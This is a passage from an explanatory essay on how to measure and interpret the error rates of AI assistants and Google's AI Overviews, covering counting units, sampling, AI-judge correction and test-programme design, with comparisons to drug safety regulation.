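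The number and type of citations were also a poor guide to accuracy. De la Fuente and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini were similarly accurate although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The company told reporters that the answers with the most impressive-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors, as quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

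Products differ a great deal, but their ranking changes from test to test. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated 10 percent of the false stories and ChatGPT repeated 40 percent. On voting questions in October 2026, however, Claude made errors about three times as often as ChatGPT. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems in the EBU test, but a newer Gemini model came second of six on voting questions a year later. Product updates may explain some of these reversals. Differences in subject probably explain others, since an assistant that is good at rejecting propaganda can still get a voter registration deadline wrong.

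## What counts as one error in an AI answer?

An adverse event happens to a particular patient on a particular date and has an outcome. Regulators may disagree about its cause, but they can usually count it. An AI answer is harder to count because it is one of many the assistant could have given, depending on the wording of the question, the conversation so far, who and where the user is, and what the search returned. A published error rate therefore depends on which questions the evaluators chose and how much text they graded at a time, and either choice can change the rate severalfold.

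### One question, many answers

Google's software may write a new overview each time someone searches. According to The Star's reprint of the Times article on Oumi's test, the same query can produce an accurate answer and, seconds later, an inaccurate one. Chatbots' answers vary too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites an audit that asked three chatbots questions based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53 percent of the questions, answers from separate new chats differed in accuracy.

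Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 decisions by American presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The second request immediately followed the first, in a new chat and with identical wording. The two scores had opposite signs in less than 1 percent of cases for the Claude models and in almost 4 percent for Gemini. Scores differed more from one day to the next, probably because the order of the decisions changed. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the results show only how much the responses vary.

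An error rate averages over this variation:

error rate = Σ *w*(*q*) × *p*(*q*)

Here *p*(*q*) is the chance that the assistant gets question *q* wrong, and *w*(*q*) is that question's share of everything people ask. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, assistant A always fails the same 10 and assistant B has a 10 percent chance of failing each one. If testers ask every question once, both assistants will have a measured error rate of about 10 percent. Asking again would expose most of B's mistakes but none of A's. If the 10 questions A fails make up 20 percent of what users ask, A's error rate in actual use is 20 percent, while B's is still 10 percent.

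A drug's risk also depends on who takes it, but health records let researchers find many of the people who actually took it. AI testers choose their own questions, so Oumi's 9 percent figure depends on both Google's overviews and the SimpleQA questions.

### Three error rates from the same answers

Oumi's February 2026 test shows how much the results depend on the unit counted. This table uses Webb's figures, and the overviews and judges are the same in every row.

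| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that gets the requested fact wrong | 137 of 1,609 answers | 9% |
| A claim that the cited passages do not support | About 1,600 of 4,876 claims | 33% |
| An answer that is wrong or has an unsupported claim | 979 of 1,609 answers | 61% |

Webb's headline figure of 50 percent untrustworthy overviews is close to a fourth figure, the 52 percent of answers that were correct but had an unsupported claim. Webb defines a trustworthy overview as both correct and fully supported, so the headline figure should have been 61 percent.

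Grading each answer as a whole can also hide false statements. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. The question was about his age, so the answer counted as correct.

If an answer passes only when every claim in it is supported, longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being supported, a three-claim answer has an 86 percent chance of passing and a 13-claim answer has a 51 percent chance. A developer could improve its score under this rule by making answers shorter. If the score were based on individual claims instead, the developer could raise it by adding obvious statements that any source would support.

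### Why one test found 33 percent and another 11

A few weeks after Oumi's second round, Xu and colleagues found that 11.0 percent of claims in Google's overviews were unsupported. Both results can be right because the tests differed in at least four ways.

SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts, while more than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, which news sites cover heavily.

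They also compared the claims with different amounts of text. Oumi's judge was given only the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues' judge could use anything on the saved pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluHard* that a judge with only fragments can reject a true claim because the evidence is elsewhere on the page, or accept a false one because an ambiguous phrase seems to confirm it. Oumi's approach tests whether the linked passage is enough for a reader who checks it, and Xu and colleagues' approach tests whether a patient reader could find support somewhere on the saved pages.

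The claims were probably different sizes. Webb describes checking each sentence, whereas Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts. If one fact lacks support in an overview of three sentences with four facts each, one of the three sentences fails (33 percent) but only one of the 12 facts does (8 percent). Xu and colleagues' overviews averaged 12.9 claims and Oumi's about three, although Oumi's may also have had fewer claims because answers to SimpleQA questions were shorter.

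Finally, the judges were different models. Oumi's staff checked their judge by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes. Even people don't always agree. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students marked about 120 claims from research answers and agreed 92.5 percent of the time on whether the source backed the content. An automatic judge that saw only search snippets matched the students' consensus on 81.8 percent of claims, and one that could read full texts matched it on 87.9 percent.

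Only a test of both methods on the same overviews could show how much of the gap each difference explains. The gap nearly disappears when each whole answer is counted as one unit. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9 percent of overviews were fully supported, and Oumi classed 39 percent as correct and fully supported.

### How many wrong answers an hour?

The Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour multiplies a rate by a number of searches. The full calculation has three parts:

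wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share that show an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

Google handles about 570 million searches an hour, but news outlets used different figures for the error rate and the share of searches that show an AI overview. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a total of up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, which would result from a 9 percent error rate if half of all searches showed an overview.

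| Version | Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | All | 10% | Over 57 million |
| The Times | All | 9% | About 51 million |
| Chandler | Half (implied) | 9% | About 26 million |
| Using Xu and colleagues' share | 13.7% | 9% | About 7 million |

The last row is the most realistic because it is the only one that uses a measured share of searches, but that share comes from trending searches. Google showed an overview for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. Depending on the mix of questions and other searches, the total could be from about 5 million to 33 million. The error rate is just as uncertain. If overviews were wrong on 3 percent of ordinary searches instead of 9 percent, the last row's figure would fall to about 2 million.

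"Millions an hour" is therefore plausible. For errors to reach 20 million an hour at a 9 percent error rate, overviews would have to appear on about 39 percent of all searches, nearly three times the share that Xu and colleagues found.

Counting each unsupported claim as an error would produce a more alarming number from the same evidence. If 13.7 percent of searches show an overview, Google displays about 78 million overviews an hour. If those overviews contain an average of 12.9 claims each, and 11 percent of the claims are unsupported, that makes about 110 million unsupported claims an hour.

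### From error to harm

None of these totals is a count of people harmed. Hospitals have long distinguished errors from injuries. Under the Council of Europe definitions in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, a medication error is a preventable event that may lead to harm or misuse, while an adverse drug event is an injury. Most medication errors cause no injury, and patients can be injured by drugs that were prescribed correctly.

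Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, measured errors and harm at a children's hospital. While doctors were still prescribing on paper, reviewers found 1,399 clinical errors in 9,635 medication orders, or 14.5 per 100. They judged that 353 of the errors could have caused harm serious enough to need treatment. Only 14, or 1 percent of all the errors, were linked to actual harm in the patients' records.

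That 1 percent can't be applied elsewhere. *Patient Safety of Perioperative Medication Through the Lens of Digital Health* describes a study of medicines given around the time of surgery, in which a third of the preventable errors (51 of 153) led to an adverse drug event.

The choice of denominator can also affect whether a system looks safer or more dangerous. In the first 70 days after Westbrook and colleagues' hospital switched to electronic prescribing, harmful errors rose from 1.45 to 1.55 per 1,000 orders but fell from 10.0 to 8.8 per 1,000 errors. The two rates moved in opposite directions because the number of errors per order had gone up. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

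A false AI answer does harm only if someone relies on it and has something at stake. A wrong year for a museum's opening rarely matters, but a wrong voter registration deadline can keep someone from voting. The harm an assistant adds also depends on what users would have believed without it. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test did not examine whether ordinary search results would have given better answers. Drug researchers subtract the heart attacks that would have happened without the drug, but nobody has a comparable figure for the false beliefs people would have held without the assistant.

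### Did the answer cause the harm?

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

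Doctors usually consider timing, other possible causes and what happens when the patient stops the drug. They can also check whether the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again (re-exposure). This case has two causal links to assess, and the evidence for them is very different.

| Test | Did bromide cause the illness? | Did ChatGPT cause him to eat bromide? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Symptoms appeared after he began eating it | He consulted ChatGPT first |
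| Other causes | Tests made the main alternatives unlikely | He had studied nutrition, read about the dangers of salt and wanted to experiment |
| Stopping | He recovered, though he also received other treatment | Nobody can withdraw an answer he has already read |
| Re-exposure | Nobody tried it | Doctors could repeat the question but not his conversation |

The first link scores about 8 on the Naranjo scale, one point short of "definite" (scale as set out in Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024, *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*). It gets points for earlier reports, timing, recovery, the lack of a likely alternative cause, a toxic level of bromide in his body and objective evidence. The second link fits the World Health Organization's category "possible", which covers cases where the timing is reasonable but something else could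 explain the outcome.

Some medicines cannot be stopped either, because the patient receives them only once. The Liverpool causality tool, a flowchart for assessing drug reactions, has an "unassessable" option for such products, which include vaccines. A single AI answer is also received only once, although someone who asks an assistant for advice every day could stop asking.

Re-exposure looks easier for AI than for drugs, because repeating a question endangers nobody. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its response also included bromide, with a note that context matters but no specific health warning. Their experiment shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but they could not confirm that the man received it, because they did not have his conversation and could only infer that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0.

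Failing to reproduce the answer would have proved little, because an answer that appears once in 50 attempts has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in ten attempts (0.98¹⁰). Even a successful attempt reproduces only the answer, not its effect on the person who read it.

The answer the man received may not have contained a false claim. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and the doctors thought the answer probably referred to a use such as cleaning. It seems to have lacked a warning, but a judge who only marked each claim true or false might still have passed it.

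Experts also disagree about causes when the evidence is better than this. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017), Mouton, Mehta and colleagues had pairs of specialists independently assess 48 suspected drug reactions. The pairs chose the same category in 34 cases with the World Health Organization's system and in 22 with the Liverpool tool. This is one reason drug analysts rarely rely on a single case. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a signal typically takes more than one report. Several patients with the same story about bromide would be much stronger evidence against ChatGPT than one.

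### Errors that spread and errors that assistants copy

Errors are harder to count when one mistake leads to others. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) describe a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite, so every flight it suggests is wrong. If it suggests four, a tester could count four bad recommendations, one misunderstanding or one failed conversation. The four recommendations are not independent evidence of unreliability, because they all result from the same misunderstanding.

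Such chains appear to be common. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70 to 90 percent of the errors in its tests of longer conversations to the model's own earlier responses. Fan and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more frequent in later turns. Single-question tests miss these errors, but using the conversation as the unit makes longer conversations look worse. If each answer has a 2 percent chance of introducing a new mistake, a 20-answer conversation has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one.

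Counting original mistakes instead would require testers to find them. Morosini and colleagues built software to do this and tested it on conversations they had planted errors in. Even with a complete record, it ranked a faulty step first in only 74.4 percent of failed conversations at the highest error rate, though the best alternative method did worse, at 62.8 percent.

Sometimes an AI answer is wrong even though its source supports it, because the source itself is false. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a fictional hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google's overview ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory.

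Fan and colleagues would not call a copied error a hallucination, because their definition covers only unsupported statements and treats poor retrieval as a separate failure. That distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it makes no difference to a reader. Drug testers also disregard where a fault began, and a contaminated tablet fails whether the contamination came from the manufacturer or its supplier. Copied errors should therefore be counted as false claims but not as unsupported citations.

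### Defective batches or grades of harm

If false answers are treated as manufacturing defects, a tester doesn't need to find someone who was harmed. The tester compares the product with a standard and reports the share that fails. But tablets in a batch are supposed to be identical, so testing a few reveals a lot about the rest, whereas answers to different questions are supposed to differ. The closest thing to a batch is a set of repeated answers to one question, collected over a short period. If 12 of 100 answers to the museum question give the wrong year, 12 percent is a clear error rate, but only for that question.

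Another approach is to grade errors by their consequences. NCC MERP (2022), an American council on medication errors, does this with an index of nine categories.

| Category | Medication error | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | An assistant that tends to invent drug doses |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | A false answer that the user never reads |
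| C–D | An error that reached the patient without causing harm; in D, staff had to monitor or intervene | A false answer that the user reads, or has to check, without suffering harm |
| E–F | An error that may have contributed to temporary harm; in F, the patient needed hospital care | The bromide case (F) |
| G–I | An error that may have contributed to permanent harm or death, or that required life-saving treatment | A false answer with similar consequences |

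Outside testers can't use this index as it stands. They don't act on the answers they collect, so nothing they find would rank above B, however dangerous it was. They would instead have to grade each error by the harm it could cause. Dewey Square Group did something similar in its voting test when it separately counted the errors that could mislead a voter.

Grades of potential harm help testers decide which errors to investigate first, but they predict injuries poorly. At the children's hospital, reviewers thought 54 of the errors on paper charts could have caused permanent harm or death, yet only 14 errors of any grade were linked to actual harm. Those reviewers knew the patient's age, weight and illness, whereas an AI tester would have to guess who was asking. A list of chloride substitutes that includes bromide is far more dangerous to someone planning a diet than to someone who wants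 a cleaning product.

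## How should an outside testing programme be designed?

Testers can't know who is asking a particular question, but they can decide whose questions a test should represent. Voters before an election, parents of sick children and people checking football scores ask different things, so a single error rate can't describe how accurate an assistant is for all of them.

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two results that testers often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a test without enough evidence that they differ in general.

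### Drawing and weighting the questions

Ideally, testers would draw questions at random from everything people ask AI assistants, but only the developers have those records, so existing tests use substitutes. EBU researchers began with popular searches by broadcasters' audiences and kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. That suited a study of how assistants use journalism, but it favoured well-covered stories. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which miss questions that only a few people ask on any given day.

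A programme could ask a random sample of adults to copy out the last few questions they asked an AI assistant. Some people would leave out embarrassing questions, but the responses would give a rough idea of how much people use assistants for health, news, shopping and other subjects. Testers could then draw questions at random within each subject.

Testers may want to ask extra questions on subjects where errors are dangerous. Suppose health makes up 10 percent of use, but testers ask 200 health questions and 200 others. The assistant gets 20 percent of the health questions wrong and 8 percent of the rest. The raw error rate is 14 percent, but the rate weighted by use is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 percent. The extra health questions also make the overall rate less precise. Its margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the 400 questions were split in proportion to use.

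### How many questions are enough?

The formula for sampling drug outlets also works for questions. If testers expect an error rate of about 10 percent and want a margin of 3 points either way, they need:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Halving the margin of error to 1.5 points would take four times as many questions. The formula assumes the questions are independent, but ten questions about one election deadline are not, because an assistant that has the deadline wrong may fail them all.

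Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of related questions with a set of school maths problems built from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten versions each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Statisticians summarise this loss as the design effect, where *m* is the number of questions in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group:

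design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The effective number of independent questions is the total number of questions divided by the design effect. The correlation was about 0.74 for the maths problems but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, so testers should estimate it from a small pilot.

Applied to published tests, the formulas show that the number of answers can be a poor guide to precision.

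| Result | Answers or claims | Margin if all were independent | Separate topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025: a chatbot that repeats 35% of false stories | 30 answers | ±17 points | 10 stories |
| Webb: 38% of matched overviews correct and fully supported | 158 answers | ±8 points | 158 questions |
| EBU: 45% of answers with a significant problem | 2,709 answers | ±2 points | 30 questions |
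| Xu and colleagues: 11.0% of claims unsupported | 98,020 claims | ±0.2 points | 7,491 overviews |

If the correlation between NewsGuard's three questions about each story was 0.5, the 30 answers gave as much information as 15 independent answers, and the margin of error was about 24 points. A ten-point gap between two chatbots in such an audit is very weak evidence of a real difference.

The broadcasters' questions also differed in difficulty. Of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9 percent had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Even if the correlation between answers to the same question was only 0.05, the 2,709 answers gave about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the margin of error was about 4 percentage points instead of 2.

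Chance has little effect on Xu and colleagues' result, but the judge's mistakes and the unsaved social media pages could each move it by several points. More searches would not have fixed either problem.

### Testing the product people use

Testers often find it easier to use an API, which developers provide so that other companies' software can connect to their models, than to use the chat product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to identical questions through each. The study tested seven versions on nine sets of questions between March and May 2026, and accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API.

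The difference sometimes reversed the models' rankings. On questions about social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the chat product (90.8 to 93.9 percent). When Wang and colleagues copied what they believed to be the chat products' hidden instructions into the API, the gap in accuracy remained. They could not confirm that both routes used the same model. They also excluded web search as far as they could, so the gap may be different for answers with citations. But a programme meant to describe ChatGPT as people use it should test the chat product, as far as the terms of service allow.

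Testers also have to hold the subscription, language, country and settings constant, and report them. Five products on two subscriptions in three languages make 30 combinations, and each needs its own sample of answers. A small programme would do better to start with the free default version, which most people use, in one language than to spread 400 questions across all 30 combinations. It should ask every question in a new conversation with memory turned off, so that one answer can't affect the next.

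### Asking each question again

Repeated answers to one question resemble each other, so the design effect applies to them too. Suppose testers ask 400 questions five times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.6:

effective number of answers = (400 × 5) / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 2,000 / 3.4 ≈ 588

If the error rate is 10 percent and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, asking 400 questions five times each gives a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for asking each question once. Asking 2,000 different questions would reduce the margin to 1.3 points. However often testers repeat the same 400 questions, they can't get more precision than they would from roughly 667 different questions (400 / 0.6) asked once each.

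The correlation may be even higher in practice. Wang and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the chat products any two runs were either both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time on average. If the error rate were 10 percent, the correlation would be about 0.7. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, works through a case with more variable answers in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). In that case, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking it six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

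Testers who want only an overall error rate should spend most of their budget on new questions. Asking the same question repeatedly helps testers find dangerous answers that appear only occasionally, and shows whether an assistant always fails the question or fails it one time in five.

Repeats are also more useful for citations than for text, because citations change more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical searches often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers read alike. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a study by Schulte and colleagues in which two answers to the same prompt shared only about 34 to 42 percent of their combined sources. Schulte and colleagues suggest seven or eight repeats as a starting point, though they used a small set of Swiss searches.

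Some repeat tests should change the wording of the query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that the sources in AI Overviews were 29 percent less similar between a search and a cosmetically edited version of it than between two runs of the same search.

A reasonable compromise would be to ask all 400 questions once and a random 100 of them eight times, including a few rewordings. That takes 1,100 answers per product. The repeated questions show how much answers vary, and the full set gives the error rate.

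### Marking against a written standard

Testers must set the marking rules before anyone sees the answers, because the choice of threshold can greatly change the result. The EBU's journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of answers but some kind of problem in 81 percent. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later developments would not count against it.

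NPR classed answers that met every part of its standard as passes, those that met none as complete failures, and those that met only some as "muddled". Publishing the three groups separately lets readers who find the standard too strict count the muddled answers differently.

Markers should not know which product wrote an answer. When checking citations, they also need a rule for how much of the linked page to read, because that choice helped produce the gap between Oumi's results and those of Xu and colleagues. Two people should independently mark the same sample of answers, and the programme should publish how often they disagreed.

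### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People can't mark tens of thousands of claims at a reasonable cost, so large tests use an AI judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it passes. If testers know both, they can correct the result with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

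Suppose a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity marks 12 percent of answers as wrong. The corrected error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8 percent. Of 1,000 answers, about 82 are wrong, and the judge marks 74 of them. It also marks 46 of the 918 correct answers as wrong, so more than a third of the 120 answers it marks are correct.

Testers estimate the two percentages by having people mark some of the same answers, and this sample adds its own uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 1,000 independent answers and a judge whose accuracy is known exactly, the 8 percent in the example has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If people checked the judge on 100 wrong answers and 100 sound ones, the margin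 is about 5 points. With 400 sound answers instead of 100, it falls to about 3.4.

Extra checks on sound answers help more here because sound answers are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with perhaps ten examples of each kind to decide how to divide the rest.

Researchers already correct an AI model's verdicts using its measured accuracy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs that people had also marked, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

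Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for human checks because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. Asking one judge repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one set of questions.

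### What 25 checked answers can show

Webb reports that on 25 accurate overviews, Oumi's judge produced no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. This rules out a judge that is usually wrong. But by the rule of three, no false positives in 25 cases is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 12 percent. The overviews probably contained about 75 claims, which would lower that limit to 4 percent if the claims were independent.

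Even if the judge wrongly rejected only 4 percent of supported claims, an overview with three supported claims would have a 12 percent chance of failing by mistake. The share of overviews that were correct and fully supported could then be about 44 percent instead of 39. Because all 25 overviews in the check were accurate, it did not test how the judge handles inaccurate ones.

When an AI judge is used to compare two products, its accuracy must be measured separately on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI judges on exam answers from two models. In biology, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for the first model and 1.09 for the second, where 1 is no better than guessing. If testers measure a judge's accuracy on one model and use it to correct both models' scores, the better model can appear worse, with a confidence interval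 that makes the result look conclusive.

### Did Google's overviews get better or worse?

Oumi's 158 matched questions illustrate both chance and judge error. The share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent after Google changed models. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 158 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 158) ≈ 0.055

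The 14-point fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 25 points. The fall is 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in the judge's accuracy is harder to rule out, because the judge may be less likely to accept Gemini 3's phrasing. Hand-marking 100 overviews from each round would help to show whether the judge's accuracy changed.

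Accuracy rose from 89 to 94 percent on the same questions. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11, and the improvement could be due to chance.

A paired test, which compares each question's result in the two rounds, could do better. Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because models tend to get the same ones wrong. The rise amounts to about eight more correct answers. If eight questions went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, chance would produce a change at least that lopsided less than 1 percent of the time. If 12 went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong, the figure would be about 8 percent. Webb's percentages don't show how many answers changed in each direction. The rise from 85 to 91 percent in Oumi's wider results is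 better evidence of improvement, because a six-point rise would be well beyond chance even with only 1,000 answers in each round.

### Worse than what?

A testing programme should also put some of its questions to whatever people would use without the assistant, so that the error rates can be compared. An error rate of 9 percent is alarming if people would otherwise have been wrong 2 percent of the time, but reassuring if they would have been wrong 20 percent of the time.

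Ordinary search results are the obvious comparison, but a list of links doesn't give an answer, so testers need a rule for marking it. NPR's rule that one good link was enough is generous to search engines, since many people would never open that link.

Xu and colleagues' data show how much the rule matters. They scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first three links averaged 0.75, slightly more than the 0.74 for the overviews in that comparison. Whether Google's citations look better or worse than its ordinary results therefore depends on how many of those results are included.

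Comparing assistants with people would be more informative. Testers could give volunteers ten minutes to answer each question using a search engine with its AI summaries hidden. The markers who grade the assistants could then grade the volunteers' answers too, without knowing who or what wrote each one. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such answers right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". He may be right, but NPR did not test any students. Even a test of 100 questions, each answered by several people, would provide a figure for human accuracy, which is now missing.

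### Keeping evidence and hearing the developer

Testers should save each answer with its links, date, product and settings, and copy the cited pages immediately. Otherwise a developer could fairly dismiss some failures, such as those from the weather pages that changed before Xu and colleagues saved them.

Before publication, the developer should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to challenge individual verdicts with evidence. The testers would correct their mistakes and publish the objections they rejected. The developer should not control whether or when the results appear. Testers can resist pressure more easily if they announce the method and publication date before they begin.

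Giving companies a right of reply means disclosing test questions to them, and a disclosed question stops being a useful test, as happened with the failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft. Testers should therefore retire every question they disclose.

### Public or hidden questions?

A fixed public question set lets anyone repeat the test and find mistakes in it. Google could correct SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published the questions and answers. But developers can train a model on public questions or fix its answers to them one by one, and an assistant with web search may find the answer key. According to Executive Gov, a NIST draft warns that internet access during a test can contaminate the results in this way. Testers who want to study citations can't avoid the risk by turning search off.

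Publishing a drug standard does less damage than publishing the questions used to test an AI assistant. A manufacturer that knows how much amlodipine a tablet must contain still has to make tablets that contain it, but a developer that knows the 400 test questions can fix those answers and leave millions of similar ones unchanged.

Hidden questions are harder to prepare for. NIST (2026) has opened a programme that tests AI models on data kept from their developers. But outsiders have to trust that hidden questions are fair. Secrecy is also never complete for a deployed product, because every question passes through the developer's computers. New questions may be harder than the old ones, which complicates comparison between rounds.

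A mixture of hidden and public questions would work best. A programme could keep 300 of its 400 questions hidden and 100 public, then after each round publish 100 of the hidden ones with all the answers and replace them with new hidden questions. If errors fell from 10 to 4 percent on the public questions but stayed at 10 percent on the hidden ones, the developer had probably corrected the product's answers to the public questions without improving its accuracy more generally. The programme could also publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden set beforehand, so that anyone could check it against the questions once they were released and confirm that the programme did not choose them after seeing the results.

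### Who pays, and what else do they want?

A tester that takes no money from AI developers can still have a stake in the results. The broadcasters behind the EBU study own journalism that assistants use. In their report, they call for more control over that use, more prominent links to original content and attention from regulators. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, and Webb's account of its test includes an invitation to try them. The New York Times, which asked for the test, competes with AI Overviews for readers. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, so it benefits when companies worry that their chatbots rely on bad sites.

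None of this shows that the results are wrong. The broadcasters' journalists marked blind, and the questions were not chosen to provoke mistakes. But testers' interests can influence what they measure. An organisation that wants better attribution will look closely at links, and one that sells error detection has little reason to ask whether ordinary search is worse.

Drug regulators also take industry money. The FDA has collected fees from drug companies under a law passed in 1992, and the EMA gets most of its budget from fees. The companies pay whether or not a product passes, and they do not hire the laboratory that tests it. Critics still worry that regulators become too close to the companies that fund them. Private laboratories can instead benefit from finding problems. Valisure sells testing services and could expect publicity from an alarming result, but the FDA could show what was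 wrong with its ranitidine figure because Valisure had disclosed how it heated the samples.

A compulsory levy on AI developers would need a law, and a programme funded by it would depend on the developers' money. Charities, universities, libraries and consumer groups could fund the programme instead, with a limit on each one's share. The programme should publish its funders and its staff's financial interests, and set its questions and marking rules without regard to either. It should also pay someone with different interests to re-mark a random sample of answers. A search company's engineer and a newspaper's fact-checker would probably disagree about some citations, and readers could judge from the number of disagreements how far the result depends on who marks the answers.

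## How long does a test result stay valid when the product keeps changing?

Medicines also change after approval, but the manufacturer has to tell the regulator. In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before it sells a drug with a major change, such as a new formula. It notifies the agency of moderate changes, often 30 days before it ships the product, and lists minor ones in an annual report. European regulators also sort changes by risk.

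Biological drugs, which come from living cells, need extra care because a small change in manufacturing can alter a large molecule in ways that are hard to detect. Manufacturers compare the product before and after the change. European rules also call for reports of suspected harm to include the brand name and batch number so that investigators can tell which version a patient received, whereas an AI assistant's answer has no batch number to identify the version that produced it.

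### Two drugs with new formulas

Eprex is a form of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. People with kidney failure take it for anaemia. In 1998 the manufacturer removed albumin, a protein from human blood, from the European version because of concern that the protein could transmit a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, according to Northwestern University's *System Helps Curb Severe Anemia* (2004).

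Some patients on the new formula developed pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems attacked both the drug and their own erythropoietin, so their marrow almost stopped making red cells. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, counted 175 cases associated with Eprex from 1998 through 2003 and 11 with Neorecormon, a rival product. Differences in sales don't explain the gap. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years for Eprex and at most 0.2 for Neorecormon.

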